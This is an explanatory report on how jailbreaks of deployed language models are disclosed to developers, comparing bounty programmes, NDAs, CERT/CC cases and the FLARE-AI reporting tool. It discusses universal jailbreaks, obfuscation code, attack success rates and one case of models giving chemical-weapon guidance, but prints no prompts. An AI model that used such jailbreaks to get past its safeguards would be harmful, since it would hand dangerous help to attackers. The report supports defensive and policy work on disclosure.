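# Coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks in deployed language models, and its conflict with reproducible research

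## Jailbreaks, coordinated disclosure and reproducibility: the basic concepts

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. The developer's preventive measures, called safeguards, are training that teaches the model to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and rules on who may use the model. Researchers look for jailbreaks in deployed models, those already open to customers or the public, partly to measure how well the safeguards hold and partly so that developers can repair them. In computer security, the convention for handling such findings is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the affected developer first, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The convention in science is to publish enough for others to check the result, and it is often hard to follow both conventions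 with jailbreaks.

A jailbreak differs from an ordinary bug in the software that runs a model because it can succeed even when the code runs exactly as written. An ordinary bug is a flaw in the code, which a programmer can correct. Brachfeld (2026), in *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, reported that University of Maryland researchers had found 16 vulnerabilities of this ordinary kind in two widely used open-source systems for serving language models.

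### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a developer has trained a cooking assistant never to give out dessert recipes. One user finds a way of asking that yields only the recipe for lemon tart. That jailbreak is narrow because it unblocks a specific behaviour. Another user finds a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that yields the recipe for any dessert she names.

Specialists define a universal jailbreak in slightly different ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, count a jailbreak as universal when it consistently defeats safeguards across a wide variety of harmful requests. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, emphasises persistence. The harmful projects that concern Davies take many exchanges with a model, so a jailbreak has to keep working throughout, and eliciting a single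 toxic remark does not qualify. Narrow jailbreaks can still be serious if the behaviour they unblock is dangerous enough.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much effort they take to find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that every leading model could still be jailbroken, but that the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. Requests about biological misuse took about five hours to unblock, while other harmful content took ten minutes. A report that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore not very informative unless it includes the kind of request and the effort involved.

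### The materials behind a published result

The main result in a jailbreak paper is usually the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the jailbreak yields harmful output. A person or another model decides which outputs count as harmful. The rate depends on a set of materials, called the attack artefacts, and each allows a different check.

| Artefact | What it is | What a reader can check with it |
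|---|---|---|
| Test requests | The harmful requests that the researchers put to the model | Whether the requests are serious and varied, or easy ones that inflate the rate |
| Attack prompts | The exact inputs that the model received | Whether the attack works as reported, and whether it still works after a fix |
| Obfuscation code | Software that rewrites a request so that safeguards do not recognise it | Whether the method works on new requests as well as on the authors' own examples |
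| Model version and settings | Which model, on what date, with which safeguards and sampling options | Whether a different result comes from a different target |
| Outputs | The model's answers | Whether the answers were accurate and harmful, or only looked so |
| Judge | The scoring instructions, or the scoring model | Whether a stricter scorer would have found fewer successes |

The outputs and the judge matter because a model can drop its refusal and then give a vague or wrong answer, which a lenient judge will count as a success. A reader who has the outputs can score them again without running the attack.

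### How software disclosure works

Security researchers developed a procedure for disclosing software flaws long before language models existed. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines coordinated disclosure as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while a vulnerability is waiting to be fixed. The process involves the finder of the flaw, the reporter (often the same person), the vendor who makes the product, the deployer who has to install the fix, and sometimes a coordinator between them.

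1. A researcher discovers a flaw and works out what an attacker could do with it.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator if the vendor does not answer or the flaw affects several vendors.
3. The vendor's staff triage the report. They confirm that the flaw is real and rank it against their other work.
4. Everyone who knows the details keeps them private during an embargo, the agreed or announced period between notice and publication.
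5. The vendor writes and tests a patch, and the reporter confirms that it works.
6. The vendor or the coordinator issues an advisory, a public notice that names the affected products and tells users what to do.
7. The researcher publishes the technical account, sometimes with demonstration code, while deployers install the patch.

Real cases do not always follow this order. Some reports lack the detail the vendor needs to reproduce the flaw. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as the embargo lengthens and more parties join the case. Evidence that attackers are already using a flaw is usually a reason to publish sooner. A coordinator may also decline a valid report, and CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* lists low severity and lack of staff time among its reasons for doing so.

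### Where the deadlines came from

Fixed deadlines came late. In the early years of networked computing, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier recounted in his newsletter, people who found flaws told the vendor quietly and waited. CERT/CC became the clearing house for such reports, but it published only once a fix existed, and so, Schneier (2001) argued, vendors had no reason to hurry. Some threatened researchers who wanted to publish. Many flaws stayed open for years. (Vendors who want to reassure researchers on this point now offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules.)

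Frustration with this arrangement produced the full-disclosure movement, whose best-known forum was Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. Rauch (1999) defended full disclosure in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, arguing that users are better off knowing about a flaw because the honest reporter is often not the first to find it, and working exploits tend to appear after the vendor is notified but before it releases a patch. He used the term broadly, to include researchers who warned the vendor beforehand. The stricter and now more common meaning is publishing a flaw with its working details without first giving the developer time to fix it.

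CERT/CC moved partway towards full disclosure. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October 2000 the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The policy made exceptions for active exploitation, very serious or trivial threats, and flaws that required changes to a technical standard. The rule still stands, and CERT/CC defends it in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, arguing that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, but that silence until a fix appears drives researchers to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. Paller, a critic of the delay, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

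The sharpest exchange came a year later, after a run of computer worms. Culp (2001), writing as head of Microsoft's security response centre, pointed out in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that every worm exploited flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and that some reused the published code down to the file names. He added that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works. Schneier replied that vendors dismiss a flaw as theoretical until someone demonstrates it, and that demonstration code is the only way to verify that a patch works. He agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible, and he favoured giving the vendor a few weeks' notice.

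Neither Culp nor Schneier settled the matter. Culp showed that attackers copy what researchers publish, but he also said that patches had been available for up to a year before some of the worms struck, so slow installation was partly to blame. Schneier based his claim that publicity had reformed the industry on his experience of it, not on measurement. Both accepted notifying the vendor first and publishing after a fixed interval, which is roughly what became normal practice. Schneier later added that vendors respond to private notice only as long as publication remains a credible threat, which matters for every scheme of this kind.

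Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, popularised a longer deadline of 90 days. By January 2020 vendors had fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported within the deadline, according to ZDNet's *Google Project Zero shifts to full 90-day disclosures to improve patch uptake*, though that figure doesn't measure how many they would have fixed as quickly without one. In 2021 the team added 30 days for users to install patches released on time, a rule that Willis (2025) describes as "90+30".

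That arrangement ended in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero has dropped the extra month and will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team argues that language models help attackers find and exploit bugs faster, and make it more likely that several people will find the same bug during an embargo. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also shortening its deadline for the software flaws it reports to others, to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

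Some cases support the worry about rediscovery. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same flaw in an online shop. It also describes a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw that ended within hours because others had found and published the same class of bug. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that some defenders object that shorter deadlines will exhaust the people who maintain software. All of these deadlines apply to software flaws and do not bind anyone who finds a jailbreak.

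### Where a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

A researcher can report a jailbreak privately to a developer as easily as a bug, and the two can agree on an embargo, but jailbreaks are harder to confirm at triage. Many software flaws can be triggered reliably under the right conditions, whereas language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a jailbreak works one time in twenty and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. An analyst who tries it ten times will see only refusals about 60% of the time and may close the report as invalid. An attacker who tries it fifty times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

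The same arithmetic makes a fix harder to confirm. If a model refuses a jailbreak a hundred times in a row, the jailbreak could still work about 3% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.

There is also often no discrete patch to confirm. A software vendor corrects the faulty code and ships a numbered version. A model developer can train the model further, add or adjust a classifier, or restrict accounts, but any of these may stop the reported prompts while a reworded version still gets through. People disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. Google has declined to treat jailbreaks under a disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Project Zero has complained that software vendors, too, sometimes patch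 the reported symptom and leave the cause alone, but a programmer can usually point to the faulty code, which nobody can do for most jailbreaks.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak also has to decide whom to tell. A flaw in one model may recur in dozens of products built on it, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* points out, yet people who report AI flaws often tell only one vendor. When a flaw is in a shared software component, coordinators know how to trace who uses it. But a jailbreak can carry over between models from rival developers who share no code, so no list of components will identify everyone at risk. If the researcher publishes once the first developer has finished its fix, the others may still be exposed, but telling them all first means more people could leak the details.

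The last step, getting the fix to users, is the slow part for software. Willis insists that a flaw is fixed only when users have installed the update on their own devices. A hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, largely avoids this delay because the developer can update it for every user at once. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the step may never finish. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall or alter the copies people already have, so an embargo does not protect those copies.

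A developer can change a hosted model or its safeguards without telling anyone. A researcher who reruns last month's prompts and gets only refusals cannot easily tell whether the developer fixed the jailbreak, replaced the model with a newer one, or made some unrelated change. With software that users install themselves, a researcher can usually install the old version to check.

### Reproduction, replication and the conflict

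Scientists check one another's results in two ways. The first is reproduction, which for a jailbreak means obtaining the reported result again with the same prompts, model version and judge. It catches scoring errors and successes that don't recur. The second is replication, which means obtaining a consistent result with independently made materials. A second team writes its own prompts from the description of the method and sees whether it reaches a similar success rate, which tests whether the finding holds beyond the original examples. When authors withhold their prompts and code, outsiders cannot reproduce the full experiment, though they may still replicate it. If the replication fails, they cannot easily tell whether the original claim was wrong, their own attack was weaker, or the developer had changed the model in the meantime.

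The conflict is that the materials that let a scientist check a jailbreak result may also let an attacker use the jailbreak. In software, turning a technical description into a working attack usually takes skill, so Schneier could defend demonstration code while condemning point-and-click tools. With a jailbreak, the prompt that proves the claim may itself be an attack that anyone can paste into a chat window. Waiting for a fix before publishing helps only if a fix arrives and reaches every affected model. Withholding the prompts protects users only if attackers cannot work them out from the description or find them independently, and it leaves readers to take the success rate on trust. Some researchers choose gated access, releasing materials only to applicants whom they have vetted or who accept conditions, and somebody must then decide who qualifies.

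## How researchers report jailbreaks to developers, and on what terms

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets both Anthropic's Claude and a rival developer's model to answer requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks. She wants both developers to fix it, and she later wants to publish a paper about it. She can write to someone she knows at a developer, email a general safety address, apply to a private bounty, submit to an open programme, or go through a third party. Her choice largely determines who judges the finding and what she may publish.

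Most of these routes are recent. Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. But Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that, in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic began testing an invitation-only bounty that month with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes.

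### Private contacts and general addresses

The most direct route is a message to someone who works on the safeguards. It requires no application and has no published terms, so the researcher and her contact agree between themselves what she sends and when she publishes. The developer still decides how serious the finding is. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, has many such contacts. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, set the timetable for fixes on their own and do not guarantee that they will act. They also say they have needed personal contacts to get a report to the right team. Both are campaigning for a different system, but they are better connected than most people who find jailbreaks, so a researcher without contacts is unlikely to fare better.

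A researcher without contacts at a developer can write to a general address. In the May 2026 rules of its public security bounty, Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to email it enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem. Anthropic also promises there to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days, but the bounty excludes jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that an email address is a poor substitute for a reporting system that lets researchers stay anonymous and keep in touch with the developer while its staff reproduce and fix the flaw.

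Anthropic also has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. When Anthropic (2025) first invited such reports, it asked for jailbreaks that people had come across on social media and other public forums. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) covers any that the reporter has identified. For biological weapons and Anthropic's models, the form seems to be an exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers can use the form to warn the company, but Anthropic does not mention a reward, a response time or terms for publication in its invitation.

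### Application-only bounties

The private bounties pay researchers and have the most detailed terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes one. To join, a researcher applies through a form, which staff review on a rolling basis, and signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids her to reveal what it covers. Anthropic then gives her a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a copy of its latest model with the current safeguards. Her jailbreak has to get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers, and draw out detailed information across many of the questions. Anthropic's staff score the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric, and pay up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, at their sole discretion. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish anything she submits.

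OpenAI runs a similar scheme. In April, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA.

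Neither scheme covers the half of the researcher's jailbreak that concerns cyberattacks. Both also pay less than OpenAI offers for the most serious conventional security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rewards for security vulnerabilities in November, and that an exceptional critical finding can now earn more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

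Researchers can also earn money through contests run by third parties. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition with $300,000 in prizes for developing ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. A contest can attract people a developer would not have invited, but the organiser chooses the targets and dates, so it is of little use to someone who already has a jailbreak and wants to report it now.

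### Open programmes and exclusions

Anthropic's one open programme for jailbreaks covers only cyber misuse of a single model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched it on HackerOne, alongside a draft scale for grading the severity of such jailbreaks, after the US government intervened over the model. The programme pays nothing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone may submit without an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

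Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about biological ones, since the risks are severe in both fields. The timing supports them, but the difference could also reflect how much publication helps defenders. Anthropic points out that security specialists have long regarded responsible publication of software flaws as a net benefit, because defenders learn what to repair. Few people other than the affected models' developers could use a published biological jailbreak defensively, and researchers can tell those developers privately.

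The other public programmes mostly reject jailbreaks. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as prompt injection, in which text planted by an outsider takes control of a user's AI agent. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, giving as examples those that only produce rude language or information that a search engine would find. It may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. The second condition is hard for jailbreaks to meet because they often have no single fix. OpenAI also requires prompt injection attacks to succeed at least half the time. If jailbreaks had to meet the same threshold, one that works one time in twenty would be excluded, however dangerous its output.

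Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. However, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google's bounty accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack it distinguishes, and sends violations of its content rules to separate channels. These channels are reporting tools inside the product, which Google prefers for jailbreaks because it regards jailbreaks as a long-term problem. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools, they could flag a particular answer but could not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to a safety email address.

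The table compares the main programmes. Developers revise their terms often, so each row gives the date.

| Programme | Who may submit | What qualifies | Grading and reward | Publication | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed biological threat information | Anthropic, by an internal rubric; up to $35,000 | Only with express consent, even after a fix | Anthropic, March 2026 |
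| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | OpenAI; $50,000, less for partial success | The April NDA covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications | OpenAI, July 2026; OpenAI, April 2026 |
| Anthropic, form for biological jailbreaks | Anyone | Universal jailbreaks that elicit biological threat information | No stated grading or reward | No stated terms | Anthropic, March 2026 |
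| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone, without an NDA | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic; unpaid | Yes, once the parties agree the timing | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
| Anthropic, security bounty | Public | Flaws in infrastructure and code; jailbreaks go to an email address | Anthropic; paid | Yes, after written confirmation from Anthropic | Anthropic, May 2026 |
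| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Abuse and safety risks, excluding jailbreaks | OpenAI; paid | No terms in the announcement | OpenAI, March 2026 |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI disclosure programmes | Varies | Security flaws; all three exclude jailbreaks | Not applicable to jailbreaks | Not applicable to jailbreaks | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |

### What a non-disclosure agreement prevents

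An ordinary software embargo ends (CERT/CC's lasts 45 days), but an NDA in a jailbreak bounty can last indefinitely. Suppose a researcher in Anthropic's bounty submits a jailbreak in March, the company blocks it in April, and she wants to present it at a conference in the autumn. She may say that the bounty exists and that she took part, but she needs Anthropic's express consent to say anything about the jailbreak, because the agreement covers resolved jailbreaks as well as open ones and has no end date.

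HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* allow a customer to disable disclosure for its programme. A researcher in such a programme needs the company's agreement to publish any report, even one that the company has dismissed as a duplicate or as not applicable. If the company never answers her request, she may not publish. Commenters on Hacker News complained about similar terms when OpenAI launched its GPT-5.5 bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one who was interested in the subject but thought an NDA a lot to ask. We cannot tell from a few comments how many capable researchers stay away, but the terms are a drawback for some researchers that the size of the reward does not reflect.

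The agreements are also unclear about whether the researcher may tell other affected developers. Her jailbreak works on a rival's model too, and the rival cannot fix the flaw without knowing about it. Anthropic's agreement bars her from revealing jailbreaks outside the programme, which, read literally, includes emailing the rival. She could argue that she is reporting a separate flaw in the rival's product, but the same prompt demonstrates both flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous.

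Anthropic is less strict about conventional flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it encourages anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each of them. In its security bounty rules, it promises never to restrict reports about other organisations' services. But researchers still may not reveal a flaw in Anthropic's systems to a third party without written confirmation. They can easily follow both rules when each company's flaw is in its own code. This is harder when one prompt defeats both Anthropic's model and another company's, because reporting the prompt to the other company also reveals the flaw in Anthropic's model.

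Anthropic said in 2025 that it kept the bounty invite-only so that staff could give timely feedback, much the same reason it gave when it launched the first version in 2024. It requires the NDA to keep the programme confidential, including the test questions and details of the classifiers. If the questions leaked, they would no longer be a fair test, and a description of the classifiers would help attackers. OpenAI invites people from a vetted list of trusted biology testers, which reduces the number of strangers who handle dangerous material.

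These reasons justify vetting participants and keeping a jailbreak secret while it still works. They are weaker support for a permanent ban on discussing one that the developer has fixed. A developer could fairly argue for a longer embargo and for withholding the prompts, because a fix is rarely certain and the same method may work on models whose developers have done nothing. But that doesn't justify requiring a researcher to get permission to say, a year later, that she found a universal jailbreak and how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let them notify governments and other affected developers.

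In 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy with 30- and 45-day targets for flaws that it finds and reports in other people's software. Anthropic says the policy does not generally cover reports that outsiders make to the company.

### Reporting through a third party

The researcher could avoid choosing between developers by giving her report to an intermediary. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source tool designed by researchers from several universities and organisations, is meant to make this practical by preparing one report for many recipients.

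Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the rest to security bodies, incident databases and other organisations. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers. They found five recurring problems in the systems' design.

- Reporting channels are hard to find and their procedures are unclear. Many AI researchers did not know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
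- Systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them in incompatible ways, so a researcher may have to study the documentation to learn whether a jailbreak counts.
- Forms ask for very different amounts of information, from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on that of MITRE, a US research organisation. Most ask only for the model's name, although developers also need the version and the means of access, such as a website or a third-party product.
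- Recipients seldom pass reports on in a form that others can process. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even where the same flaw could plausibly affect both.
- Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, which a researcher might generate while testing a model.

These findings describe the forms and the experience of the people consulted, but do not measure how many jailbreaks go unreported as a result. The team looked at Anthropic's form in July 2025, well before the open cyber programme existed, though that programme would have changed only some of the findings.

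A FLARE-AI report starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the tool refers the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and the reporter can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a structured file that recipients' software can read. It suggests which developers, agencies and databases should receive the file, but the reporter makes the final choice. If she downloads the file and sends it herself, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

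The usefulness of a jailbreak report depends heavily on how well it conveys the jailbreak's reliability. In the 2025 proposal that preceded FLARE-AI, Longpre and Appel recommended that reports about a model's outputs include how often the undesirable output appears for the relevant prompts. An analyst would then know roughly how many attempts to make before rejecting a report.

A FLARE-AI report can go to CERT/CC through its case-management platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security review the report. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on those developers' models. They can also issue a public note and an identifier in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC would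 then contact the developers for the researcher, and it has a publication deadline. But its staff may decline a report, and FLARE-AI cannot make a developer respond.

The tool was also far from complete when it appeared. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it on 1 July 2026, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations and listed other suitable recipients without sending them anything. Wider delivery was still being built. Longpre and colleagues had tried prototypes with security researchers and corrected points that confused them, but they left for future work whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledged that collecting details of unfixed flaws in one place could attract attackers. Letting reporters keep their own files reduces that risk, but every recipient still has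 to protect its copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard FLARE-AI as a first step towards the independent clearinghouse they favour.

### Usage terms, bans and safe harbour

A researcher may have broken a contract before she reports a jailbreak. Testing one involves trying to obtain harmful output, which developers' usage policies generally forbid, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. Longpre and Appel add that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", if read broadly, can deter researchers from looking for flaws. A developer that objected could threaten to sue or close her account. If the model is hosted, losing the account may be the more immediate danger, because she needs it to run further tests.

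In 2024, Longpre and co-authors asked developers to promise good-faith researchers protection from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Their 2025 paper, which had 34 authors, included sample wording for the legal protection. A developer that adopted it would publish rules of engagement for testers and commit not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher had broken them. The paper also called for bounties that cover safety flaws and for a centre to coordinate disclosure.

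Developers have adopted parts of this. Anthropic's security bounty includes a safe harbour from legal action for research and disclosure under its policy. Researchers must not exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it, must obey all applicable laws and must not attach threats or conditions to their reports. Anthropic alone decides whether they have acted in good faith, whereas Longpre and Appel would require the company to show evidence of a violation. The safe harbour does not mention account closures.

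The safe harbour in Anthropic's bounty is doubtful protection for someone who reports a jailbreak, because the bounty puts jailbreaks out of scope. HackerOne records standard and AI safe harbours separately. Its record for Anthropic's older disclosure programme, since merged into the bounty, marks the standard protection as present and leaves the AI entry blank. The blank may mean only that nobody filled it in, so this is weak evidence. Still, the clearest permission to jailbreak Anthropic's models on biological topics belongs to people in the private bounty, who sign its NDA and receive a special copy of the model for authorised testing.

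A safe harbour also has limits that no developer can remove, because possessing some material is a crime whatever the reason, and a company's promise not to sue does not bind a prosecutor. FLARE-AI therefore rejects reports containing child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues still described protection for good-faith researchers as essential in 2026, and judged AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software flaw reporting.

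Developers have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks, because the records could help someone prove negligence in court. A detailed jailbreak report would be one such record. The incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a developer ignoring a report for this reason.

### How developers share reports with one another

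If the NDA stops the researcher from warning the rival, the first developer could do so instead. Anthropic's bounty terms already give the company the right to share what participants submit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has brokered an agreement under which they share this kind of information. A universal jailbreak submitted to one member could therefore reach the others without the researcher breaching her contract.

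Little is publicly known about how often members use the agreement to share jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use it heavily and to publish how much they do. Longpre and colleagues found little sign of sharing between competitors, but they studied reporting forms and public evidence, which would not have shown confidential exchanges. Members may therefore be exchanging jailbreaks regularly, but a researcher bound by an NDA cannot confirm that the one she reported has reached the other companies it affects. Developers outside the Forum would still depend on her, or on a coordinator such as CERT/CC, to warn them.

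## What published jailbreak studies told developers first, and what they left out

When the first widely read jailbreak papers appeared in 2023, researchers contacted developers on their own initiative and decided for themselves what to publish. Their choices have varied widely since. Some have warned developers and then published everything, including code, while others have withheld every harmful prompt. One well-known jailbreaker announced a jailbreak publicly without submitting it to the developer, then withheld another a year later.

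### Notice followed by full publication

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes an automated way to generate jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues gave their results to the organisations hosting the large closed models in the study before publishing the research in full and releasing the code.

They defended this by arguing that the method was easy to implement, similar techniques were already in the literature, and any dedicated team would have found it eventually. They thought their own jailbreaks would add little harm "for the time being", because people were already sharing handwritten ones widely, but they expected the danger to grow as models began to act on their own.

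Zou and colleagues expected the examples in their paper to stop working because they had warned the developers, but they doubted that anyone could fix the underlying weakness. The warning allowed developers to block the printed examples, but anyone with the code can try to generate more. The paper's ethics statement gives no dates, so readers cannot tell whether the developers had days or months to prepare.

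Other researchers were more cautious that year. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt withheld some of their prompts. Nasr and co-authors waited 90 days before publishing a way to extract memorised training data from a model. Their attack was not strictly a jailbreak, because they wanted to recover data rather than get round a refusal. But the wait matches the deadline that Project Zero popularised for software, and it shows that researchers could apply a fixed embargo to an attack on a language model.

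### When a jailbreak affects several developers

An embargo is simplest when only one company has anything to fix. In January 2025 CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, Cullen's notice about a jailbreak that Dave Kuszmar had reported. The notice includes a reply thanking Kuszmar for disclosing his findings and promising to keep working to make the models more robust.

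Three months later, CERT/CC coordinated a much larger case, described in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It involved two conversational jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models with almost the same wording. Kuszmar had apparently reported one of them (CERT/CC spells his name differently in the two notices), and Jacob Liddle had reported the other. CERT/CC rated each low in severity on its own, but thought the number of affected services made an attack more likely. It described both methods in general terms and printed no prompts.

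CERT/CC gave the date it notified each company, which few jailbreak researchers do. It told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, which it lists as the vendor of Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days, Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC usually allows 45. It also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks, but does not list Microsoft among the companies it notified.

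With any single publication date, a coordinator who discovers late that another company's model is affected can either postpone publication for everyone, which leaves users of the other models uninformed for longer, or give that company less time to respond. CERT/CC seems to have given less time.

Only DeepSeek sent a statement, dated three weeks after its notice. Its staff argued that the model had invented the confidential settings in the reported example, so nothing had leaked. They called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and said they would keep improving the model's protection. The notice lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, though CERT/CC elsewhere names it among the affected services. The contradiction seems to come from a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability, since DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked.

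CERT/CC also wrote that various developers had sent statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. It did not name them, and it recorded no statement from any of the six companies other than DeepSeek. Some of the six may have made changes without replying. But users of Claude or Gemini could not have learned from the notice whether the model was still vulnerable.

Kuszmar and Liddle had a coordinator to contact the companies, but Rich Barton-Cooper, who later co-wrote the critique of disclosure programmes discussed above, mostly had to do this himself. In the summer of 2025 he was writing software to generate fictional records of AI agents misbehaving, which he needed to build monitors that would catch such behaviour. He planned to release the code, but on 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse its central prompt. It took him two to three hours to turn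 the prompt into a universal jailbreak that worked reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried.

He started telling developers that month, through official programmes where he could find them and informal contacts otherwise. In October he reported a universal jailbreak, apparently the same one, to SpaceXAI's safety address. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that he received only an automated reply.

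Some developers fixed the flaw, while others kept releasing vulnerable new models. SpaceXAI is hard to place in either group. Barton-Cooper found Grok 4 among the easiest models to jailbreak in the autumn of 2025, but Grok models resisted the same prompt much better when he tested them later. The company may have acted on his report or strengthened its safeguards for unrelated reasons. A developer's failure to answer is poor evidence that it did nothing, but it leaves the researcher unsure when it would be safe to publish.

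### Keeping the prompts back

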